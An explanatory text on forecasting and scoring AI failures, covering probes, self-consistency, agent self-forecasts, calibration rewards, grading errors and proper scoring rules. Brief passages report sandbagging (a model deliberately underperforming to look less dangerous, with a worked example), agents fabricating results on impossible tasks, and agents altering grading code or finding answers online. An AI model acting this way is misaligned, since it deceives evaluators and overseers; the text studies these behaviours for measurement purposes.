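A linear probe leaves the model unchanged. It is a regression like the ones assessors use, but its features are the model's activations. The developer runs the model on the prompt, stops just before the answer would begin, and records the activations in one layer at one of the last tokens. After doing this for many questions with known results, the developer fits a weight for each activation. Forecasting the result for a new question then requires only running the model on the prompt.

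*LLMs Encode Their Failures* applies such probes to mathematics and coding. One of its datasets contains about 4,000 competition problems with difficulty ratings based on the results of secondary school students. Probes trained to predict these ratings from the model's activations had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with them, while probes trained to predict the model's own success rate reached only 0.40 to 0.64. Even so, the probes trained on the model's success rate identified its failures better than the students' ratings did.

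The forecasts got worse when the model reasoned for longer. The table shows results for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with three levels of reasoning, on mathematics problems. A problem counts as solved if the most common of five answers is right.

| | Low reasoning | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems answered correctly | 86.6% | 91.4% | 92.0% |
| AUROC, linear probe | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
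| AUROC, small neural network on activations | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| AUROC, word frequencies in the question | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| AUROC, length of the question | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.46 |

The paper's explanation is that reasoning separates the two kinds of difficulty. The model writes more on problems that people find hard, even those it nearly always solves, while information about its own chances of success becomes harder for a linear probe to extract. The neural network's recovery at the high level fits this explanation. But the two predictors that use only the question's text also got worse, which suggests that the remaining failures depend less on anything visible in the question. Some may result from reasoning errors that could not be predicted beforehand.

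These AUROCs are also noisy. Each is an average over three benchmarks, one of which has 30 problems. At high reasoning the model got 28 of those right, so a third of the average depends on only two failures. The results on the competition problems are more reliable because the test set has 2,975 problems. They show the same decline, with the probe's correlation with the model's success rate falling from 0.58 at low reasoning to 0.40 at high.

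Probes can also do well on code. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length. Beating a simple baseline like length does not show that the activations hold information missing from the text, or that a model can predict its own failures better than another model can. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe that read the activations 48 tokens into the reasoning had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for surface features of the text. Across questions, though, the probe did not beat every predictor that read only the visible text.

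### Agreement among repeated answers

If a model gives a different answer each time, most of its answers must be wrong. Agreement is the share of answers that match the most common one. If a model answers the date question five times, giving 1,693 three times and 1,692 twice, its agreement is 0.6. Longer answers with the same meaning, such as "1,693 days" and "the gap is 1,693 days", should count as the same. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a measure called semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning and calculates how widely the probability is spread across the groups.

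*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) compared agreement among sampled answers, stated confidence, and an equal mix of the two, using three open reasoning models on 17 tasks. Suppose the model gave confidences of 95, 90 and 85 percent the three times it answered 1,693. The average confidence is 0.90 and the agreement is 0.6, so the mix is (0.6 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.75 and the predicted probability of failure is 0.25. The table gives the AUROC for each signal.

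| Signal | Answers | Mathematics | Science | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Equal mix | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |

Combining agreement with stated confidence over two answers worked better than using either signal alone over eight. With two answers, agreement can only be 0.5 or 1, so it sorts the questions into two groups. Stated confidence can then rank the questions within each group. Using fewer answers saves compute, because every extra answer from a reasoning model requires another long run.

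Agreement fails as a predictor when a model makes the same mistake every time. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) cites an audit in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48 percent of the difficult science questions where more than 80 percent of its answers agreed. The paper itself finds that reasoning makes errors more consistent, which weakens the signal in the models that people now use most for hard problems. None of the signals is dependable on such questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared agreement, stated confidence and P(True) on 50 science questions. Their rank correlations with correctness were 0.31, 0.21 and 0.19, too close to tell apart with so few questions.

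### Giving a system its own record

Barkan and colleagues tested whether models become less confident about a kind of task after repeatedly failing at it, as people usually do. They offered each model a series of nine contracts, each for one programming task. The model could decline a contract or accept it, gaining $1 if it succeeded and losing $1 if it failed. It could see all its earlier results. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them and would break even on average if it accepted every contract.

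GPT-4.1 went on accepting nearly every contract and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting contracts about half the time by the fifth one, and its profits rose. Its AUROC did not improve. It earned more because accepting fewer contracts let it use the limited ability it already had to tell likely successes from likely failures. A model that accepts half the contracts and succeeds on 65 percent of those earns an average of 15 cents per contract offered. All the models still predicted success more than half the time, although they had failed half the time. Their decisions were roughly rational given their forecasts, so the losses came mainly from the forecasts.

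In *RPRA*, Ashley, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) asked eleven open models to predict, before answering, whether another model would grade their answer "great", "ok" or "bad". Small models often did no better than guessing. Giving a model a "report card" with its most common grade on each of five benchmarks raised average prediction accuracy by up to 55 percentage points. Report cards need no training, so they also work on closed models. Fine-tuning on past grades worked about as well for the smallest Llama model, raising accuracy by 52 points, but added only 7 points for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

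These gains probably come more from recognising the benchmark than from judging individual questions. If a small model's answers are rated "bad" on 95 percent of competition mathematics problems, a predictor can reach 95 percent accuracy on them by recognising the type of problem and always predicting "bad". That is useful for sending mathematics to a larger model, but it does not identify the 5 percent of problems that the small model could have handled.

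### Forecasts by agents

Barkan and colleagues asked ten models to forecast their success after every step of 499 software tasks. Although an agent learns more about a task as it works, only four models were significantly better at telling success from failure at the end than at the first step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident over the course of a task. Some models had reasoning turned on, but it did not improve their forecasts.

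Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had one copy of a model work on 100 programming tasks and other copies forecast whether it would succeed. One forecast came before the work began, one after a review of the finished code, and one after a review with instructions to look for bugs. The table gives the average forecast of success, with the AUROC in brackets.

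| Model | Actual success | Before the work | After a review | After a search for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

Seeing the finished code did not improve the forecasts and may have made them worse. In one case, the forecast before the work was a 45 percent chance of success, because the task depended on a setting whose exact name was hard to find. After seeing plausible code, the reviewer raised the forecast to 82 percent, but the code failed. The researchers suggest that reviewers anchor on how reasonable the code looks. However, the differences in AUROC are small relative to the uncertainty from testing on 100 tasks. The 95 percent interval for GPT's forecasts before the work was 0.50 to 0.75.

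Asking for bugs made every model less overconfident. For GPT, it lowered forecasts by about the same amount on successes and failures, which simple recalibration could also have done. For Gemini and Claude, it seems to have lowered them more on failures, but the difference could be due to chance. Forecasts can also fall without becoming better informed. When copies of Claude watched the work in progress, their average forecast fell from 58 percent when the work was a quarter done to 17 percent when it was three quarters done, and the drop was somewhat larger for successes than for failures.

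An agent can also recognise a problem and carry on regardless. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) gave 64 tasks that could not properly be completed to an agent based on GPT-5.5. One task was to recover eleven records when only five had ever existed. The agent identified the obstacle in 84.4 percent of the tasks, but it also stopped, gave the right reason and avoided making up a result in only 40.6 percent of them. Agents also fail at many possible tasks, so a firm that wants a failure probability has to ask for that specifically, rather than ask whether the task is possible.

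### When a system grades itself

Whatever made a model's answer wrong can also make its check of that answer wrong. A model that leaves out a leap day when it counts the days between two dates may well leave it out again when asked whether its answer is true. Kadavath and colleagues found that models tend to rate their own answers as more plausible than they should. Models of every size were also better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from smaller models, perhaps because small models make cruder mistakes.

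Favouritism seems to be a smaller problem. In a test on 25 tasks, Kaddour and colleagues found that GPT's average forecast was 74 percent for its own code and 51 percent for Gemini's. But Gemini's average forecast was also higher for GPT's code (91 percent) than for its own (72 percent). GPT's code passed more often over the full 100 tasks, so some of the difference was justified. Both models were overconfident about both sets of code.

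A more serious conflict would arise if a system could benefit from a false forecast. Barkan and colleagues discuss sandbagging, in which a system deliberately scores below its ability, for example to appear less dangerous. To hit a chosen score, it has to predict which questions it can answer. Suppose it predicts 80 percent success on a 100-question test, its true rate is 60 percent, and its target is 40 correct answers. It would try to answer 50 questions correctly, expecting to get 40 right, but would get only 30. Barkan and colleagues argue that such undershooting would probably be detectable in current models. Better self-prediction would help honest users but also make sandbagging harder to catch.

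Probes and agreement are less exposed to these conflicts because neither relies on the system's statements about itself. The software around a system can also distort the result. Chen and colleagues tried a version in which that software, rather than the agent, wrote every notice that a task was being abandoned. A naive score still credited the agent with stopping correctly on 53 of the 64 impossible tasks.

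### What training can change

Developers often train models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which encourages guessing. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes an alternative called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, in which the model also states a confidence and the reward depends on both. In a common version, the reward is

z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. If the true chance of being right is p, the average reward works out as p² − (c − p)². The best confidence to state is therefore p. The first term also removes the incentive to fail on purpose that a reward for calibration alone would create. A model that always answers wrongly and states zero confidence earns 0, while an honest attempt with a 70 percent chance of success earns an average of 0.49.

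In practice, the models may never try the confidence values they need to learn. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that, before such training, three small reasoning models gave a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5 percent of their responses. They then trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, with the reward above, which improved its calibration but not its AUROC. After training, its accuracy was 39.1 percent lower on a hard mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7 percent lower.

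This happens because training adjusts each confidence value in proportion to how often the model already uses it, so a value that almost never appears gets almost no adjustment, however good it would be. The model can lower its average overconfidence by moving between a few high values, without learning which answers should get a low one.

Their remedy is an extra stage of training beforehand. They sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and that answer's own result. If 30 of the 50 are right, the target is 0.8 for a right answer and 0.3 for a wrong one. They then balance the data so that every target appears equally often, and train the model to imitate the reasoning only in right answers. Across 16 benchmarks, this improved calibration and discrimination for five methods of confidence training, while accuracy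 stayed similar. The balancing probably matters a good deal. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* describes training Gemma 3 4B on targets that were nearly all high, which taught it to answer "95 percent" to everything.

Most of this training applies to confidence stated after the answer. But *CALIBER* (2026) trains a model to state its confidence both before and after reasoning, and *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trains agents to give, at every step, their chance of eventual success.

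## Collecting forecasts and outcomes to score

To score any of these predictors, a firm needs a record that pairs each forecast with its outcome. A badly kept record can make a predictor look better or worse than it is, and some of the flaws can't be fixed later.

### Deciding what counts as failure

The firm should first write down what counts as a failure. An answer of "about 1,700 days" to the date question may be fine for a history essay but wrong for an interest calculation. Failure can be harder to define for agents. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent can reach the correct outcome in an unsafe way. To invent an example, it might pay the right refund without checking who the customer is.

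The scorer also needs a rule for whether refusals and timeouts count as failures. For predicting failures, it usually makes sense to count a refusal as a failure, because the user still doesn't have the work. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) warns, however, that scoring refusals as failures can make a system look less capable than it is.

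Small differences in how failure is defined can change the results substantially. Kirgis and colleagues cite the benchmark CORE-Bench, which underestimated Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 17 percent because its limits on numerical answers were too strict. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that the definition can also affect which predictor scores best. Anyone who chooses the definition after seeing the forecasts can therefore choose one that favors a particular predictor.

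### Fixing the time of the forecast

The next decision is when the predictor makes its forecast and what it may look at. In Kaddour and colleagues' programming tasks, an agent forecasting before the work began could read the code and its history but could not run or change anything, since it might otherwise have based its forecast on its own attempt at a solution. After the work, the agent could also see the finished change, but it still had read-only access so that it could not see the test results.

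They also asked for forecasts when the work was 25, 50 and 75 percent done. Between the 25 and 50 percent points, Gemini's AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, while Claude's fell from 0.62 to 0.52. Pooling the three points into one score would hide these changes.

Percentages like these are hard to use live because nobody knows how many steps a run will take until it ends. A firm could instead ask for a forecast after every tenth step. But the score for step 40, say, would then cover only runs that last that long, and these may well fail more often than shorter ones.

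### Freezing the predictor and keeping a log

The firm freezes the predictor, including its prompt and any recalibration, before the first forecast that will be scored. If the predictor is a commercial model, the firm should also pin the version, since the provider may update it. Once someone adjusts the predictor in response to an outcome, that outcome becomes fitting data, and the firm needs new instances for scoring.

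The log should record each forecast before the outcome exists, along with the instance, its source, the time, and the versions of the system and the predictor. The outcome goes in later. Kirgis and colleagues recommend also keeping the grader's input, rubric and decision, which makes it possible to find grading mistakes months afterwards.

Some forecasts will be missing. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent for a number from 0 to 100, and if they could not read a number in the reply, they substituted an estimate based on how many errors occurred during the run. A firm can use a different rule, but it should choose the rule in advance and mark the affected entries. Dropping those entries is risky because unreadable replies may be more common when a run has gone badly.

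### Keeping fitting and scoring apart

As with assessors, the firm should split its data by task rather than by row. It should hold out whole sources if it wants to know how the predictor does on new ones, such as unfamiliar repositories. Recalibration needs a third set, separate from those used for fitting and scoring.

The data is especially easy to split wrongly when forecasts are made during a run. With one forecast per step, an agent that takes 40 steps on each of 50 tasks produces 2,000 forecasts but only 50 outcomes. If the firm splits those rows at random, nearly every test row will come from a run that also has rows in the fitting data.

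The same 2,000 rows can also make a score look far more precise than it is. One remedy is a cluster bootstrap, which draws whole tasks at random with replacement, recalculates the score, and repeats this many times to see how much the score varies. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* does this for its live tests. For its other tests it resamples individual steps, and it acknowledges that the resulting intervals understate the uncertainty.

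### One run or several

If a system succeeds on a task 70 percent of the time, even the best forecast, a failure probability of 0.3, has a squared error of 0.09 when the system succeeds and 0.49 when it fails. Its expected Brier score on a single run is therefore

0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21

If a task's failure probability is p, a forecast of exactly p has an expected score of p(1 − p). The average of this value over all tasks is the noise floor, the best expected score that forecasts made before the run can achieve.

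Running each task once doesn't reveal the lowest Brier score a predictor could achieve. Imagine two systems that each fail 30 percent of the time. One has a 30 percent chance of failing on every task, while the other always fails on the same 30 percent of tasks and never on the rest. A predictor that always predicts a 0.3 chance of failure scores about 0.21 on both. That is the best achievable score for the first system, but a predictor that correctly identified which tasks the second system fails would score 0.

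Running every task twice shows how much of a predictor's error comes from randomness in the system's behavior rather than from poor prediction. The first system's two runs will disagree on about 42 percent of tasks, and the second system's will never disagree. If a system fails a task with probability p, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so half the share of disagreements estimates the floor, p(1 − p).

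Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times. Where they could, they set the temperature to zero, which removes the deliberate randomness in how a model picks its next token. Outcomes still varied, which they attribute to causes such as rounding differences that depend on how busy the servers are. A firm should test with the settings it will use in service.

Princeton HAL's results for 26 customer-service tasks allow a rough estimate of the floor, the Brier score that a perfect forecast made in advance would get. The group's agent leaderboard page *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)* gives an outcome consistency of 0.538, or 14/26, which suggests that all five runs agreed on 14 tasks. The other 12 must then have split four to one or three to two, and counting the disagreeing pairs of runs puts the floor between 0.09 and 0.14. GPT-5.2's stated confidence had a worse Brier score, 0.224, even though the model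 gave that confidence after each run, with its own work in view.

Running a task again uses as much of the budget as running a new one. New tasks usually make a score more precise than repeated runs do, because runs of the same task tend to have similar outcomes. A reasonable compromise is to run every task once and a random sample of them a second time.

### When the recorded outcome is wrong

Suppose a grading program flips a share e of outcomes at random, turning failures into successes and successes into failures. The recorded failures are then the true failures that the program left alone plus the successes that it flipped. A true failure rate p shows up in the record as

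p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = p(1 − 2e) + e

If 10 percent of outcomes are flipped, a true failure rate of 0.05 appears as 0.14 and a rate of 0.90 appears as 0.82. A perfectly calibrated predictor will therefore look overconfident at both ends of the range. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes that collecting more examples generally doesn't remove this bias, and that a majority vote among several graders may not either.

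Real grading errors often go mostly in one direction. The 26 tasks above come from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers under a written policy. Its airline section originally had 50 tasks, but *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reported errors in the benchmark, and Rabanser and colleagues put the number of faulty airline tasks at 24. In one task, the policy allowed compensation for a delayed flight only if the customer changed or cancelled the booking. The customer wanted to do neither, yet the answer key required the agent to send a $150 certificate, so any agent that followed the policy failed the task.

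A later version of the benchmark, τ²-bench, has similar faults. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent that correctly added fares of $402 and $306 and told the customer the total was $708, but the grader checked for "1628".

Removing the 24 faulty tasks substantially changed the measured calibration. The table compares Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* with its *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, averaging over the 13 agents on each page. It also lists GPT-5.2, whose results on all 50 tasks come from Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)* page for the original version. Calibration error here is the average gap between stated confidence and observed success across groups of similar forecasts, so lower is better.

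| | All 50 tasks | 26 clean tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, average of 13 agents | 44% | 62% |
| Calibration error, average | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| AUROC, average | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Accuracy, GPT-5.2 | 52% | 68% |
| Calibration error, GPT-5.2 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| AUROC, GPT-5.2 | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Rabanser and colleagues expected this improvement, since an agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Removing the faulty tasks cut the average calibration error by nearly a third. Discrimination hardly changed on average, probably because it was already so low. GPT-5.2's AUROC rose, but 26 tasks are too few to support a firm conclusion.

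Dropping tasks weakens the comparison because it also changes the mix. The remaining 26 tasks may be easier, and that alone would make overconfident agents look better calibrated. Correcting the answer keys and regrading the same tasks would isolate the effect of the errors.

It is also uncertain which tasks are faulty. Kirgis and colleagues audited the same 50 tasks and found errors in 25, but only 20 of those were among the 24 that Cuadron and colleagues had flagged. Five of the tasks that were not flagged may therefore also be faulty. The rubric that Kirgis and colleagues gave their AI judges covered only runs graded as failures, so it could not catch false passes. False passes also occur, and Kirgis and colleagues list agents that found the answers online and agents that altered the grading code.

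Wrong labels in the fitting data do a different kind of harm, because they can distort the fitted model's confidence. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) trained a model to choose among options. The model's average confidence was 6.6 points above its accuracy with clean labels, but 12.3 points below when 20 percent of the labels were wrong. A firm that fits and scores a predictor with the same faulty grader may not notice this, because the predictor will match the faulty labels. Recalibration does not reliably fix the problem, since *LWCal* (2026) finds that the standard methods can become unreliable when the labels they use are wrong.

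### Correcting the score

Meteorologists also score forecasts against imperfect observations. Ferro (2017) showed in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error* that with ordinary scores, a forecaster can do better by predicting the faulty record than by predicting the truth. For example, if a task has a true failure probability of 0.05 and the grader flips 10 percent of outcomes, the correct forecast of 0.05 has an expected Brier score of 0.129. A forecast of 0.14, nearly three times the true probability, has a better expected score of 0.120.

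Ferro's solution is an error-corrected score. As Bessac and Naveau (2021), in *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations*, explain, it is built so that its average against the faulty observations equals the average of the ordinary score against the truth. For random flips, the following formula has that property:

corrected score = [(1 − e) × S(recorded outcome) − e × S(opposite outcome)] / (1 − 2e)

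S is the ordinary squared error. In the example, the forecast of 0.05 gets −0.11 when the record shows a success and 1.015 when it shows a failure. Both scores fall outside the 0 to 1 range of squared error, but because the record shows a failure 14 percent of the time, they average 0.0475. This equals p(1 − p), the average score of a perfect forecast when there are no grading errors.

Correcting scores for grading mistakes requires knowing the grader's error rate. If the grader fails good work more often than it passes bad work, the correction needs a separate rate for each kind of mistake. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) corrects calibration error using only the average label error in each group of similar forecasts, without identifying which individual labels are wrong.

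The best way to estimate these rates is to regrade a random sample by hand. *SALUS* (2026) did this for a benchmark of database queries and found faulty tasks in 68 of a random sample of 200, or 34 percent (95 percent interval roughly 27 to 41 percent). A firm should count incorrectly graded outcomes instead of faulty tasks, since an agent can fail a faulty task because its answer is actually wrong.

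Regrading only the cases that look suspicious can bias a predictor's score. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026) corrected a benchmark by checking questions that one system had answered confidently but got marked wrong. This finds errors efficiently, but the paper acknowledges that it leaves the overall error rate unknown. Cleaning up scoring data this way would also be unfair, because it would fix the grading errors that made a predictor's confident forecasts look wrong but keep those that made its forecasts look right.

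Ferro also warns that changes in the quality of observations can hide real changes in forecast performance. If a firm improves its grader halfway through the year, it should regrade the earlier runs before comparing the two halves.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Some outcomes are never observed because people act on the forecasts. Suppose a firm's agent receives 500 requests a week, and the firm sends the 100 with a predicted failure probability above 0.30 to its staff instead. The firm never learns whether the agent would have failed on those 100, so it can't check any forecast above 0.30. It also won't find out if a new version of the agent can handle some of the flagged work. Refusing the flagged requests has the same effect.

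Researchers with a benchmark can avoid this by running the agent on every task and working out afterwards which tasks a rule would have skipped. A firm can get most of the same benefit by running the agent on a random share of the flagged requests anyway. Staff still do the work the customer receives, while the agent tries the same requests in a sandbox, a sealed-off copy of the firm's software where its actions have no real effect.

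Suppose the firm picks 20 of the 100 flagged requests at random and the agent fails on 12. Each of the 20 represents five flagged requests, so the estimate is 60 failures in the 100. If the agent also failed on 40 of the 400 unflagged requests, its estimated base rate is (60 + 40) / 500, or 20 percent. Using only the unflagged requests would give 10 percent, and pooling all 420 runs without weights would give about 12 percent. Brier scores and calibration checks need the same weights.

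With only twenty runs, the 95 percent interval for the failure rate among flagged requests is about 36 to 81 percent. The firm may have to collect results for a month or two before it can judge how accurate its high forecasts are. It should also select the requests with a random number generator, because staff would probably pick the ones that looked safe.

Failures can also go unseen among the unflagged requests, particularly if the firm relies on complaints. A customer who gets a plausible wrong answer may never find out, so the firm should have someone grade a random share of the unflagged answers too. WeatherNation's *New Rating System Charts a Path to Improved Tornado Forecasts* reports that tornado records are similarly biased towards populated places, where people are more likely to see and report a tornado.

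## Scoring probabilities against a baseline

In 1884, Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of three months of tornado forecasts. Twice a day, he had forecast whether each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States would have a tornado. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) combines the results in one table.

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
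| Forecast: tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast: no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6 percent of the time. G. K. Gilbert pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2 percent of the time.

Finley's forecasts still contained information. A tornado followed 28 percent of his tornado forecasts and less than 1 percent of the others. Accuracy doesn't show this because tornadoes are rare, so easy "no" forecasts make up nearly all of the total. Gilbert subtracted the hits expected by chance. If Finley had issued his 100 tornado forecasts at random, about 1.8 of them would have been right. There were 123 occasions with a tornado, a tornado forecast or both, so Gilbert's measure is (28 − 1.8) / (123 − 1.8), or 0.22. A score of 0 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

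Accuracy is similarly misleading for failure predictors. If an agent fails on 2 percent of its tasks, a predictor that always forecasts success is 98 percent accurate but useless for identifying failures.

### Two scores for probabilities

Let p be the failure probability that a predictor gives to a task, and let y be 1 if the system fails and 0 if it succeeds. The Brier score for that task is (p − y)². The logarithmic score, or log score, is −ln(p) if the system fails and −ln(1 − p) if it succeeds. If the system succeeds, a forecast of 0.3 gets a Brier score of 0.09 and a log score of 0.36. If it fails, the same forecast gets 0.49 and 1.20. Both scores are averaged over all tasks, and lower is better.

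Definitions of both scores vary, and published figures are comparable only if they use the same one. Many authors leave out the minus sign in the log score, which makes higher values better. Others sum the squared errors for both outcomes, failure and success, which doubles the Brier score.

### Why honest forecasts score best

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score proper if forecasters cannot improve their expected score by reporting something other than what they believe. It is strictly proper if reporting anything else makes their expected score worse.

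The proof for the Brier score takes two lines. Suppose a forecaster believes that the failure probability is q but reports p. The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term is the noise floor, which the forecaster cannot change. The term before it is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so only the honest report, p = q, minimizes the expected score. For the log score, the expected value is −q ln(p) − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), and setting its derivative to zero also gives p = q.

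Absolute error, the distance between p and y, is improper, as *Evaluating Probability Forecasts* (Lai, Gross and Shen, 2011) points out. Its expected value is q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p. If q is 0.3, this equals 0.3 + 0.4p, which is lowest when p is 0. A forecaster who honestly reports 0.3 expects a score of 0.42, while one who reports 0 expects 0.30. Absolute error therefore rewards forecasters for rounding every probability to 0 or 1. *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend* (Sop Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports a consensus in weather forecasting that only proper scores should be used.

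### A record of 1,000 tasks

Suppose predictor A gives each of 1,000 tasks a failure probability of 0.1, 0.3 or 0.6. A firm then runs its agent once on each task, and the agent fails on 200 of them.

| A's forecast | Tasks | Failures | Observed failure rate | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 600 | 30 | 5% | 30 |
| 0.3 | 300 | 90 | 30% | 63 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 80 | 80% | 20 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 113 |

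In the first row, each of the 30 failures adds 0.9², or 0.81, and each of the 570 successes adds 0.1², or 0.01. The row's total is 24.3 + 5.7 = 30. The three rows add up to 113, so A's Brier score is 0.113.

To tell whether 0.113 is good, the firm needs a baseline. The simplest one gives every task the base rate of 0.2. Its Brier score is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.160. The skill score is the share of the baseline's score that the predictor removes:

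skill = 1 − 0.113 / 0.160 = 0.29

A skill of 0 means the predictor is no better than the baseline, 1 means it is perfect, and a negative value means it is worse than the baseline. On the log score, A gets 0.372 and the baseline gets 0.500, so A's skill is 0.26.

On the same record, average absolute error, which is an improper score, would reward A for rounding its forecasts to 0, 0 and 1. A's average absolute error would improve from 0.254 to 0.140, but its Brier score would worsen from 0.113 to 0.140 and its log score would become infinite.

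### Confident errors

The two scores differ most when a predictor is confident and wrong. The table shows the penalty under each score when the system fails on a task.

| Failure probability given | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 0.01 | 0.980 | 4.61 |
| 0.001 | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 0 | 1 | infinite |

Suppose A had given its 600 safest tasks a failure probability of 0.001 instead of 0.1. The agent failed on 5 percent of them, so the new forecast would be too low by about 0.05, and the original was too high by about the same amount. The Brier score would still be 0.113, but the log score would rise from 0.372 to 0.450, and A's skill on it would fall from 0.26 to 0.10. A firm that lets its agent delete customer records without review would want to know about this change, because it is dangerous to rely on a forecast of 1 in 1,000 when the risk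 is 1 in 20.

Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, argues from a similar case that meteorologists should stop using it. If an event has a 10 percent chance of happening, a forecast of 0 gets a better Brier score on average than a forecast of 25 percent, because 0 is closer to 10 percent. Jewson finds this plainly wrong, since a forecast of 0 rules out something that happens one time in ten. But the correct forecast of 10 percent beats both on average, under either the Brier score or the log score. The example shows that proper scores can rank two wrong forecasts differently, and which ranking is better depends on how the forecasts will be used. Gneiting and Raftery relate each score to the decisions people make with forecasts. The Brier score gives equal weight to users who act at a 2 percent risk and users who act at a 50 percent risk, while the log score gives much more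 weight to those who act at very low or very high risks.

A practical drawback of the log score is that a single task can decide the result. If A had given a failure probability of 0 to one of the tasks that failed, its log score would be infinite regardless of its predictions on the other 999. This is a problem for models' stated confidence, which is often 100 percent. The log score is also sensitive to grading mistakes, because one success wrongly marked as a failure can worsen the score as much as dozens of ordinary errors.

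The usual solution is to move extreme forecasts to a limit. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, keep all probabilities between 0.001 and 0.999, so the penalty for a forecast can't exceed 6.9. With a limit of one in a million, the maximum penalty would be 13.8. The limit is arbitrary and can change which predictor scores best, so the firm should fix it before seeing any outcomes.

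The choice of score often makes little difference. Turtel and colleagues trained copies of an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, to forecast news events, using a different proper score as the reward for each copy, and tested them on 965 new questions. The copy trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score, 0.1648, and the copy trained on the log score had 0.1653. On the log score, the log-trained copy did better, with 0.513 against 0.519. Both differences are small compared with the gain from training, since the original model's Brier score was 0.1861. A firm can reasonably use the Brier score as its main measure and report the log score beside it, unless very small probabilities matter to its decisions.

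### Systems with different failure rates

If a system fails at a rate r, always forecasting r gets a Brier score of r(1 − r). That is 0.25 for a system that fails 50 percent of the time, 0.16 at 20 percent and 0.0475 at 5 percent. So for a system with a 5 percent failure rate, a predictor that forecasts 5 percent for every task has less than half of A's Brier score, although it does not distinguish between any two tasks.

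Raw Brier scores therefore favour predictors for systems that rarely fail. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) shows that higher accuracy improves a model's Brier score even if its confidence stays the same. For example, if two models both assign 90 percent confidence to every answer, one that is right 60 percent of the time scores 0.33 and one that is right 80 percent of the time scores 0.17.

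A model can beat a fixed baseline without giving any sign of which of its answers are wrong. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compares models' stated confidence on four-option questions with a baseline of 0.1875, the expected score of a model that guesses at random and says it is 25 percent sure. A model that gets 90 percent of the questions right could easily beat this by saying "75 percent" every time, which would score 0.1125. The baseline for that model should instead be 0.09, the score it would get by always saying "90 percent."

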